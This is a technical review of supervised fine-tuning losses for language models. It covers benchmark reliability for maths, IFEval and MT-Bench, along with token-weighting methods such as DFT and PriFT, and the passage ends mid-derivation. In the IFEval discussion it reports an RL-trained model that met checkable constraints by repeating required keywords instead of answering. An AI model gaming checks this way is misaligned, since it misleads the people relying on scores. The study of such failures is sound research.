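# Supervised fine-tuning on annotated responses: its limits for reasoning and instruction following

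## Supervised fine-tuning and the tests used to judge it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model that has already been pretrained on a large body of general text. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. SFT continues this kind of training on a much smaller set of examples. Each example pairs a prompt with a written response, and training raises the probability that the model gives to that response. Developers use SFT to turn a base model, which only continues text, into an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests, and to teach particular skills such as mathematics. The method is less dependable on models that are already strong. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) found in *Critique Fine-Tuning* that SFT can lower these models' mathematics scores when the responses are poor.

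In a mathematics example, the prompt is a problem and the response usually contains a chain of thought (the written reasoning) followed by the final answer. The target text is usually called the annotated response, whoever wrote it. People wrote the responses in some early instruction datasets, while other responses come from websites. WebInstruct, for instance, is a collection of questions and answers that language models extracted from educational and quiz sites and tidied. Wang and colleagues made three training sets of 50,000 examples from it. One kept the original answers, one kept only answers that OpenAI's GPT-4o judged correct, and one used new answers written by GPT-4o. They estimated that over 50% of the original answers were wrong, but GPT-4o judged about 56% of the same pool correct when it wrote critiques of them, so "roughly half" is the safer reading. When a stronger model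 writes the responses, it is called the teacher and the model in training is called the student. Reasoning data typically comes from such teachers or from automated pipelines, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compares LLaMA-13B, a base model, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after SFT on conversations. Both were asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, and then for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA repeated phrases about the money supply, while Vicuna explained the effect on interest rates, inflation and employment. For the smaller 7B model, SFT on about 3,000 conversations doubled the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation described below, but raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice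 test of knowledge, only from 35.2 to 37.3. This small amount of SFT therefore mostly changed how the model answered, though training on the full set of conversations raised the MMLU score to 47.1.

### The loss

The standard SFT loss is the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For a prompt *x* and an annotated response *y* of *T* tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

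Here θ denotes the model's parameters, and π is the probability the model assigns to token *t* of the response, given the prompt and all earlier response tokens. Training adjusts θ to reduce the average loss over all examples.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 6 × 7?", the annotated response is "It is 42", and each word counts as one token. With made-up probabilities and natural logarithms, the loss is:

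| Target token | Model's probability | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| It | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| is | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| 42 | 0.1 | 2.303 |
| Whole response | 0.04 | 3.219 |

The probability of the whole response is the product of the three token probabilities, and the loss is the sum of their negative logarithms. If an update raises the probability of "42" to 0.4 and leaves the others unchanged, the loss drops to 1.833 and the probability of the response rises to 0.16. The tokens do not all affect the parameters equally, as the next section discusses.

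The model predicts each token from the annotated text before it, even where it would have written something else. The formula does not measure whether the response is correct, so if the response had ended in "43", the same training would have made "43" more likely. It also gives no credit for a correct answer in different words, such as "The product is 42".

### On-policy data, off-policy data and reinforcement learning

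A model's policy is the set of probabilities it uses to choose the next token. Responses sampled from the model being trained are on-policy data, while those from any other source, such as people, websites or teacher models, are off-policy. The terms describe where a response came from, not how good it is. On-policy data can become off-policy during training: if researchers sample answers from a model once, keep the correct ones and train on them for a long time, the model moves away from the version that wrote them. Yu and colleagues describe a mismatch between off-policy expert text and the student model's own distribution, which can damage abilities the student already had.

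Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (hereafter RL) needs prompts and a checking program, but no annotated responses. The model samples several complete responses, called rollouts, to each prompt. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, used 16 per prompt. The program gives each rollout a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They trained with GRPO, which compares each reward with the group average, then makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. If 4 of 16 rollouts are correct, the average is 0.25, so those four become more likely and the other twelve less likely. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the comparison favors none of them. Unlike SFT, RL trains the model on its own responses and uses the wrong answers as well as the right ones, but the reward applies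 to the whole response and does not identify the step that went wrong.

### The maths tests

Research on SFT for reasoning often uses five math tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems. MATH contains problems from school competitions, and many papers use a 500-problem subset called MATH-500. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level problems. AMC23 and AIME24 come from two American competitions, the 2023 AMC and the harder 2024 AIME. Researchers normally score only the final answer.

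AIME24 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 points. A model that scores 13.3% has solved four problems, one more than a model that scores 10%. AMC23 usually has 40 questions, worth 2.5 points each, although *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses a version with 83. Each question on MATH-500 is worth 0.2 points.

Chance adds to the problem, because a model that samples its answers solves different questions on different runs. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. The 15-point figure can hardly be a standard deviation on AIME24, because the score from 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, says instead that scores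 from two seeds can differ by 15 points, which is more plausible and still larger than many published gains.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Averaging does help: with eight rollouts per question, *Stepwise Think-Critique* has a standard deviation of 2.0 points on AIME24. Some movement remains. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B scores 42.9, 43.8 and 47.5 on AIME 2024 under three seeds, each score already an average over eight rollouts. More runs also cannot turn thirty questions into a large sample of mathematics. For a model that solves 20% of such problems, the standard error of a single run is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 30), or 7.3 points, and repetition removes only the part that comes from random sampling of answers. (When two models sit the same questions, some of the rest cancels in the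 comparison.)

Tests also become less useful as they age. *One Symptom, Three Levers* reports that some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but fail on tests that appeared after their training data ended. MATH-500 has become too easy for the strongest models, and *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that several recent reports on frontier models leave it out.

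### IFEval

IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a simple program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) defines 25 types of instruction, including word limits, required or forbidden words, a set number of bullet points, JSON output and a ban on commas. Each of its 541 prompts contains one to three such instructions. The paper doesn't give the total number of instructions, but its percentages are consistent with 834, the number in the released data.

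One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, with the name, location and year, in fewer than 487 words. The program counts the words but does not check the history, so a short answer with the wrong builder would pass.

IFEval results can be totaled by instruction or by prompt. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a reasoning model, includes a prompt in IFEval's format that asks for advice on stress in at least three bullet points and less than 100 words. A response with four bullet points and 130 words scores one out of two at instruction level. It fails at prompt level, where a response must follow every instruction to count as a success. The model's developers used IFEval's own checker to compute a reward for RL, and a response earned 1 only if it passed every check.

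Scoring can also be strict or loose. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as written, which can be unfair. For example, a model that ends an email with the required sentence in bold fails because the asterisks that mark the bold break the match. Loose scoring checks the original and seven altered versions, which remove the markdown emphasis, the first line, the last line or some combination of these, and accepts the response if any version passes. A response can then pass despite an opening such as "Sure, here it is:", but an overlong response may also meet its word limit once the first line is removed.

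The choice among the four scores matters, since GPT-4's original results range from 76.9% (prompt level, strict) to 85.4% (instruction level, loose) on the same responses. Wang and colleagues report instruction-level scores, while *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. A steady overall score can also hide changes on individual prompts. In *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, Senthil Kumar (2026) ran Qwen3 models with and without a reasoning trace before the answer. The prompt-level score changed by at most 3.5 points, yet between 10% and 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail.

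### MT-Bench

MT-Bench tests models on open-ended requests, whose answers no simple program can grade. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, maths, coding, science and the humanities. Every question has two turns. For example, one question asks the model to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then to rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Another language model, the judge, grades each turn from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. The original judge was GPT-4. When GPT-4 and a human expert compared two answers and neither called a tie, they chose the same answer in 85% of cases, compared with 81% for two human experts.

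The same study looked for biases. Judges tended to prefer whichever answer came first, though this affects only side-by-side comparisons, not the usual MT-Bench score. They also favoured longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. Judges may also favour their own answers, but there was too little data to tell. GPT-4 graded mathematics poorly, accepting a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but this fell to 3 when it was given a reference answer. MT-Bench's standard scoring supplies such references for maths, reasoning and coding.

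Newer judges have not removed these difficulties. *Judging the Judges* (2026) finds that length bias differs between families of judge models, so a correction for one may not suit another. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues had five models answer MT-Bench and grade one another. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers averaged 5.99 with one judge and 8.39 with another, and three different models came first depending on the judge. MT-Bench scores from papers that used different judges are therefore not comparable.

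### Disagreement between the two, and their standing in 2026

IFEval does not check whether an answer is true or useful. A model that learns to write longer answers could score higher on MT-Bench, whose judge favours length and does not count words, but lower on IFEval because it breaks word limits. Pyatkin and colleagues found the opposite trade-off when they used RL to reward obedience to checkable constraints. Accuracy on the constraints rose, but a GPT-4.1 judge rated the new responses lower as answers to the underlying request. In an extreme case, the model responded to a maths problem about a flower shop, which came with a list of required keywords, by printing the keywords over and over. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found more generally that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of instruction following.

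By 2026 IFEval is close to saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the point where the leading models score near the ceiling and the test can no longer reliably distinguish them. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had already measured GPT-5 at 95.9%. Its harder variant of the test has ten related versions of each prompt, and a model gets credit only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 lost 18.3% of its score on this variant, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B lost 61.8%. The all-ten rule accounts for part of any such loss, because a model with an independent 96% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only about two times in three.

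Pyatkin and colleagues suspect that developers have fitted their models to IFEval's 25 instruction types, so they built IFBench with 58 new ones. Leading models scored below 50% on it in 2025. Researchers now report results on both tests, as in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). IFEval can still measure improvement in the small models used in most SFT experiments, since Qwen3-1.7B, for example, passes only about 62% of its prompts.

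MT-Bench remains in use, but it is poor at detecting small differences between systems. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score 42 systems and estimated the smallest difference that the test can detect with one judge. At 80 questions, it was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 5, or about 1 point on MT-Bench's own scale. All 17 published MT-Bench gains that Anand collected were smaller than this. The estimate used a generic scoring guide, and the threshold was slightly lower with MT-Bench's own instructions. The estimate also counts disagreement between judges as error, so a gain of half a point may still be repeatable with the same judge.

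## How the loss weights each word of a response

The NLL loss has one term for each token of the annotated response, but the tokens to which the model gives a low probability have the most influence on the training update. Since 2025, several groups have attributed the weak results of SFT on strong models to this imbalance and have proposed losses that give unlikely tokens less weight.

### The pull of a single token

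At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores *z* into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Let *y* be the annotated token and *p* its probability. When its logit rises, *p* rises at the rate p(1 − p). If the loss at this position is some function f(p), the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_y} = f'(p)\,p\,(1-p)$$

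For NLL, f(p) is −log p and its derivative is −1/p, so the gradient with respect to the correct logit, f′(p)p(1 − p), simplifies to −(1 − p). Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the correct logit in proportion to 1 − p. The simpler loss −p has derivative −1, so training raises the correct logit in proportion to p(1 − p). Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, derive the general form of these weights for any loss that falls as *p* rises, although their lemma omits a minus sign.

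| Probability of the annotated token | Push under NLL | Push under −p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) gives a token with probability 0.01 about ten times the weight of a token with probability 0.9, while a loss of −*p*, where *p* is the token's probability, gives it about a ninth of the weight. Both losses also lower the logits of all the other tokens, and for these logits too, the −*p* update is the NLL update multiplied by *p*.

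The choice of loss can greatly change how much the unlikely tokens in a response contribute to the gradient. Suppose that 90 of a response's 100 tokens have a probability of 0.9 and ten have a probability of 0.01. Those ten tokens supply 52% of the summed gradient magnitude under NLL but 1.2% under −p. These shares matter more than the absolute sizes because AdamW, the usual optimizer, largely cancels the overall scale of the gradient.

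In the earlier example "It is 42", the model gave "42" a probability of 0.1. That token receives 56% of the push under NLL and 18% under −p. Which is better depends on why "42" was unlikely. If the model does not know the product, this is the token it most needs to learn. If the annotation is wrong, or if the model would have worded the answer differently, it is better not to train on the token. The probability is 0.1 in every case, so a loss that depends only on *p* gives the token the same weight in all three.

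### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the −p gradient from reinforcement learning. They started from the policy gradient, the rule behind algorithms such as GRPO. It samples a response *y* from the model and raises its log-probability in proportion to a reward *r*:

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

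SFT takes its response *y\** from a dataset and samples nothing. Its gradient can still take the same form. First write it as a sum over all possible responses, with an indicator that is 1 for *y\** and 0 for everything else. Then multiply and divide each term by the model's probability of that response:

$$-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

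In this form, SFT looks like RL with a reward of 1 for an exact copy of the annotated response, multiplied by a weight of 1/π, where π is the model's probability of writing that response. If the probability is one in a thousand, the weight is 1,000. Wu and colleagues argue that this weight causes unstable updates and overfitting to rare examples.

Their correction multiplies the loss by the model's probability, which cancels the weight. The probability of a whole response is usually minute, so they apply the correction to each token separately. The result is Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT):

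$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol sg ("stop gradient") means that the training program treats that factor as a fixed number, which takes one line of code. Since the gradient of log p is ∇p/p, the gradient of each term is −p × ∇p/p, or −∇p. This is also the gradient of −p, so the two losses produce the same updates even though their values differ. Without the stop-gradient, each term would be −p log p, whose gradient is −(1 + log p)∇p. That gradient changes sign at a probability of about 0.37, so training would lower the probability of every annotated token already below that level.

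Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath-CoT, a collection of maths problems with worked solutions. They tested them on MATH-500, OlympiadBench, AIME24, AMC23 and Minerva Math, a further set of quantitative problems. For each question they sampled 16 answers at temperature 1.0, the setting at which a model draws tokens exactly according to its probabilities. The averages over the five tests were:

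| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

SFT lowered the largest Qwen model's AIME24 score from 6.68 to 2.48 and its AMC23 score from 27.96 to 26.09, though the paper's text describes these changes as a marginal improvement. DFT raised the AIME24 score to 8.56 and the AMC23 score to 45.00.

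The gap between the losses is well supported. Li and colleagues trained the same model on 67,000 of these problems and measured averages of 20.23 before training, 22.67 with NLL and 36.51 with −p. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) obtained 20.95, 23.54 and 35.89 in *PriFT*. A poorly chosen learning rate for SFT does not explain the gap, since DFT beat SFT at all four rates that Wu and colleagues tried on the 1.5B model.

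Wu and colleagues also trained for three passes on about 45,000 problems with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, after removing wrong answers. The 1.5B model then scored 29.16 with SFT and 38.19 with DFT. Better responses and longer training thus improved the SFT score by most of the amount that the new loss had on NuminaMath, and the gap between SFT and DFT shrank from 13.6 points to 9.0.

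### Does the policy-gradient reading explain the gain?

The equation is exact, but it only multiplies and divides by the same number. A weight of 1,000 would cause high variance in an algorithm that had to wait for the model to produce the annotated response by chance. SFT avoids this variance because it reads the response from the dataset and computes the gradient directly. The gradient on the logits is also bounded. The factor 1/p multiplies ∇p, which contains a factor p, so the two cancel and leave 1 − p, which is never more than 1. The argument therefore supports only a relative claim, that NLL favours unlikely tokens over likely ones.

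The successful method also departs from the derivation by weighting each token separately instead of the whole response. When Wu and colleagues multiplied the loss by the probability of the whole response, the 1.5B model averaged 15.75, slightly less than before training. The probabilities were so small that little signal remained. Using the geometric mean of the token probabilities raised the average to 17.21, compared with 31.58 for the token-level loss. Most of the gain therefore comes from shifting weight among the tokens of a response.

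Like NLL, DFT does not reward a correct answer that is worded differently from the annotated response. In effect, it maximises the expected number of annotated tokens the model would reproduce if it sampled each one with the preceding annotated text as context.

Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, offer a different theoretical defence by showing that SFT maximises a lower bound on the expected RL reward and that DFT maximises a tighter one. However, their reward is again an exact match with the annotated response. DFT also scored below SFT in their medical experiments with 10,000 examples, despite its tighter bound. They attribute this to drift away from the base model during training.

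An experiment by Li and colleagues gives more direct evidence that the harm comes from unlikely tokens, and this evidence does not depend on the policy-gradient argument. They ranked the training tokens by the probability the 1.5B model gave them before fine-tuning, then trained on selected parts of the ranking. NLL, −p and a third loss all gave their best results when training used only the top 10% of tokens. When NLL was applied to every token, most of its shortfall came from the bottom 10%.

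Many of these tokens may matter little to the mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that the tokens to which the DFT model gave the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. A solution can usually be written without a particular "let", but NLL still pushes the model strongly towards the annotator's phrasing at such points, which may also contribute to the forgetting discussed in the next section.

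### Answer format and sharper sampling

The LLaMA scores before training are too low to measure mathematical ability. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 1.00 overall and scored 1.86 on MATH-500. Yet Li and colleagues found that it gave the tokens of the NuminaMath solutions a mean probability of roughly 0.8, about the same as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which averaged about 15 on the tests. Predicting a solution is easier than finding one, but such low scores alongside such high probabilities suggest that the LLaMA model often failed to produce a usable answer at all. It is a base model, and the test questions were in a chat format. Part of its rise from 1 to 11 must come from learning to answer in the expected form.

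The comparison between SFT and DFT is fairer because both models learned from the same solutions with the same layout. But accuracy alone still cannot distinguish a model that reasons better from one that more often reaches a readable final answer.

When solutions are sampled at temperature 1.0, a loss that makes the model's probabilities more extreme can raise accuracy a great deal without teaching the model any mathematics. If each token of a 500-token solution has a 0.5% chance of a fatal error, the solution has an 8% chance of avoiding one. Lowering the chance per token to 0.1% raises that figure to 61%. Wu and colleagues found that DFT pushed many token probabilities towards 1 and others towards 0.

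In the PriFT experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 40.5% on MATH-500 before training, but it solved 89.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Much of the room for improvement was therefore in reliably solving problems the model could already solve sometimes. Over all five tests, DFT raised average accuracy from 20.95% to 35.89% but lowered the share of problems solved at least once from 64.12% to 53.86%. SFT also lowered that share, to 55.52%.

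To control for differences in uncertainty, *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) rescales the logits of an NLL-trained model until its average uncertainty matches that of a model trained with a new loss, then compares their accuracy. The adjustment was equivalent to lowering the temperature by about 7%. The paper does not apply this control to DFT, so it remains unknown how much of DFT's gain a lower temperature would reproduce.

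### Where the simpler loss wins and loses

Li and colleagues asked when −p is the better choice. They placed it and NLL in a single family:

$$f_a(p) = \frac{1-p^a}{a}$$

As *a* approaches 0, the loss becomes −log p, and at *a* = 1 it is 1 − p, which trains in the same way as −p. The gradient on the correct token's logit has size pᵃ(1 − p). This is largest at p = a/(a + 1), which is 0.5 for *a* = 1 and 0.91 for *a* = 10, so a larger *a* shifts weight towards tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. Focal loss, an older method for image recognition, instead gives more weight to hard cases. The researchers also tested a cruder method, which uses NLL but ignores every token with a probability below 0.2.

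They compared the losses in three domains and used the mean probability of the training tokens, measured before SFT, as a sign of how well the model knew each one. This was 0.76 to 0.81 in maths and 0.50 to 0.59 in medicine. It was 0.01 to 0.07 for puzzles in which keyboard characters form the shapes of large letters and the model has to read the word. Typical results were:

| Domain and model | Before training | NLL | −p |
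|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.23 | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.55 | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Medicine, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 21.89 | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.00 | 35.20 | 0.00 |

In maths, −p performed best on all four models. NLL restricted to tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 did about as well, reaching 38.16 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so NLL works well once the least likely tokens are removed. In medicine, the averages differed by less than two points, although scores on individual tests differed by ten points or more in both directions. On the puzzles, −p never produced an exact answer, and it made the outputs less similar to the right ones than before training. The similarity score of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.9 to 10.2. When nearly every token starts with a probability of 0.01, −p gives almost all its weight to the few that the model can already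 predict.

Sampling temperature may explain part of the difference between the large win for −p in maths and the tie in medicine. Li and colleagues sampled the maths answers at temperature 1.0 but used temperature 0 in the other two domains, where the model always takes its most likely token. Sharper probabilities could therefore help −p in maths but hardly at all in the other domains. The temperature difference cannot explain the collapse on the puzzles.

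Other experiments broadly fit the pattern. On maths, the advantage of −p increased with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, from 3B to 32B parameters. In coding, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 77.8 with −p and 74.7 with NLL. Instruction tuning was tested in seven languages that the models had little ability in, including Wolof and Zulu. NLL scored higher in every language on both models tested, averaging 16.1 and 16.2, compared with 11.5 and 13.3 for −p.

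### General instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 base models of three sizes on about 140,000 general instructions paired with responses. They compared the two losses on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges pairs of answers to the same request. After a correction for answer length, the models trained with −p won 41.0% of comparisons at 3B, 49.6% at 7B and 57.5% at 14B.

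They read this as the same pattern in a single domain, with only model size changing, but the learning rate and batch size changed too. The learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 3B model, 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 7B model and 1 × 10⁻⁶ for the 14B model, and the batch size fell from 8 to 2. The fiftyfold difference in learning rate between the smallest and largest models could partly explain the reversal.

The comparison also does not establish whether −p protects instruction following. AlpacaEval 2 does not test whether responses meet explicit constraints, as IFEval does, and a win rate between two trained models does not show whether training improved either one.

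### New facts and wrong labels

Confidence weighting has a drawback when the training data contain facts the model has not learned. Wu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine. SFT raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while DFT lowered it to 30.14%. They concluded that DFT tends to reinforce a model's existing predictions, and they recommend ordinary SFT for teaching facts.

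When Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2-7B on medical exam questions, the better method depended on the amount of data. With 10,000 examples, DFT lowered the average score from 31.38 to 29.19, while SFT raised it to 33.37. With 100,000 examples, DFT reached 38.06 and SFT 35.71. DFT gives an unlikely token a small weight that grows as the token becomes more likely, so it may learn new facts more slowly than SFT. This evidence suggests that the objection is strongest for small datasets.

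Wrong labels pose the opposite danger. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, which already answered 82% of the science questions in OpenBookQA correctly. With the original labels, accuracy rose to 95.0% under NLL and 93.4% under −p. After they corrupted some labels, accuracy was 27.0% under NLL and 91.6% under −p. The NLL result is surprisingly low, since guessing among the four options would give 25% and they describe the noise only as small. A drop is still consistent with the gradient, because a wrong label is usually an unlikely token and NLL weights such tokens heavily.

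This result also makes the explanation based on a model's knowledge less clear. Li and colleagues class the clean version of the task as one where the model is weak and the noisy version as one where it is strong, although the model and the questions are the same. Similarly, their theorem shows that −p reduces errors faster at the start of training on a strong model, but only if the proportion of wrong labels is high enough. The advantage of −p in maths may therefore depend on flawed or arbitrary tokens in the solutions as well as on the model's knowledge.

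Fine-tuning can make even a capable model worse. In the PriFT experiments, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, on about 35,000 Python coding examples. Its average score on four coding tests fell from 51.83 to 43.86 with SFT and to 42.19 with DFT. By Li and colleagues' account, these conditions should have favoured −p.

### Limiting drift and loss of diversity

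DFT computes its weights from the model as it trains, so a token that starts out likely gets a large weight, becomes more likely, and then gets an even larger weight. Wang and colleagues tracked this effect on 64 held-out medical examples. The tokens that the original model had favoured soon approached a probability of 1, while the fifth of tokens it had favoured least moved towards 0.

Zhu and colleagues counter the drift with Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT). It adds a penalty to the DFT loss that grows with the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of a frozen copy of the base model. With 10,000 medical examples, ASFT averaged 42.03, far above both SFT and DFT. In maths, with 100,000 examples and Qwen2.5-7B, ASFT scored 30.50 and DFT 26.04, but with 30,000 examples DFT was slightly ahead. The frozen copy raised memory use from 39 to 88 gigabytes, though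 a version that trains only a small set of added parameters needed 41.

The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the method on a much larger model, the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5.2. *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control* (2026) replaces the fixed anchor with a moving one, a blend of the current model and an ordinary SFT model, so that each round of training changes the model only by a limited amount.

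PriFT keeps the weighting but takes the probabilities from the original model, so the weights stay fixed during training. This requires one extra pass through the data, which adds about a sixth to the compute needed to train for two epochs. PriFT-prob uses the original probability as the weight. PriFT-mass keeps or drops each token according to how it ranks among the alternatives, so a token with a probability of 0.3 stays if it was the most probable option. TALR is a softened form of DFT that keeps every weight at or above a set minimum. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged over the five maths tests.

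| Method | Weight on each token's NLL | Average accuracy (%) | Solved at least once in 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20.95 | 64.12 |
| SFT | 1 | 23.54 | 55.52 |
| DFT | current probability | 35.89 | 53.86 |
| TALR | power of current probability, with a minimum | 36.70 | 58.06 |
| ASFT | current probability, plus penalty | 35.90 | 60.85 |
| PriFT-prob | original probability | 39.65 | 68.62 |
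| PriFT-mass | 1 or 0, from original ranking | 40.67 | 69.60 |

DFT and PriFT-prob differ only in which model supplies the probability, and that change alone adds almost 15 points to the share of problems solved at least once. Giving likely tokens more weight therefore does not have to cause the narrowing seen under DFT. On a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, PriFT-mass again had the best average, but the share of problems solved at least once fell slightly.

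Lost diversity matters most when RL follows, because RL can reward a correct answer only if the model sometimes produces it. Wang and colleagues ran the same RL procedure on several of the fine-tuned models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the SFT model rose from 23.22 to 42.67 and overtook the DFT model, which rose only from 36.36 to 39.63. PriFT-mass reached 47.65. On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT kept its lead over SFT, so the reversal does not hold for every model.

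Rewarding uncertainty at every token does not solve the problem. In *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026), such a reward lowered the average of three scores from 51.3 to 50.4. Applying it only to the most uncertain 20% of tokens raised the average to 52.3, a small gain. *SED-SFT* (2026) likewise encourages variety only where several continuations are plausible, since most structural words have one sensible form.

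Other methods use entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary, to distinguish between reasons a token may be unlikely. Entropy is high when an annotated token has probability 0.01 because it is one of a hundred reasonable options. If the token has probability 0.01 because the model puts 0.98 on a different one, entropy is low and the annotation contradicts a confident prediction. DFT gives the token the same weight in both cases. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives little weight to tokens that contradict a confident prediction, to limit forgetting, but it averaged 23.06 at maths in the PriFT comparison, no better than SFT. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weighting continuously according to how concentrated the model's prediction is.

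Researchers disagree about how to weight a token that contradicts a confident prediction by the model. The method in *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) also combines probability with entropy, but Yu and colleagues describe it as giving such tokens more weight, on the view that they mark errors worth correcting. Giving them more weight or less can each be reasonable for some data, because the model may be wrong about the mathematics, or the response may just contain a sentence the model would never have written.

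## Learning from responses someone else wrote

Reweighting the loss changes how much each token counts, but the text is still off-policy, meaning the model didn't generate it. Training therefore never teaches the model to continue from its own mistakes, and it doesn't reinforce solutions the model would have found itself. Part of the apparent weakness of the NLL loss comes from using off-policy text.

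### Errors that compound

During training, the model continues prefixes that the annotator wrote, but at test time it continues its own text, including its mistakes. Yu and colleagues list this mismatch, known as exposure bias, as one of the intrinsic limits of ordinary SFT.

Suppose a solution takes 200 steps and the model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each one. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without one is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. This estimate is too low if the model notices and repairs some of its mistakes, and too high if one mistake makes the next more likely, which can happen because the model then has to continue text unlike its training data.

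In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more errors when their context contained their own earlier errors. Gemma 3 12B kept working correctly for longer when its context included only its most recent turns, but prompting it to check its own work did not fully remove the effect. Older turns can be removed only when the task does not depend on them, and most mathematical solutions depend on their earlier steps.

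Imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert from demonstrations, has a standard bound for this problem. Let *H* be the number of steps, *R* the largest possible total reward, and ε the model's error rate on prefixes written by the expert. The model's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about *RH*ε. For a maths problem graded only on its final answer, *R* is 1. With 200 steps and an error rate of 1%, the bound is 2, which exceeds the largest possible reward and so guarantees nothing. If every step can earn a point, *R* equals *H* and the bound grows with the square of the number of steps.

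*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that imitation with the NLL loss can avoid this growth. The argument is simplest for an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation. Until the model first departs from the expert, its text is identical to the expert's. The chance that it departs somewhere in a response is therefore the same whether measured on the expert's text or on the model's own. If every response with a departure counts as a total failure, with a penalty of at most *R*, the model's behavior after the departure no longer matters.

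It remains to bound the chance of a departure. Minimising NLL is maximum likelihood estimation of the distribution over complete responses, and the error of that estimate falls as the number of demonstrations *n* grows. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives

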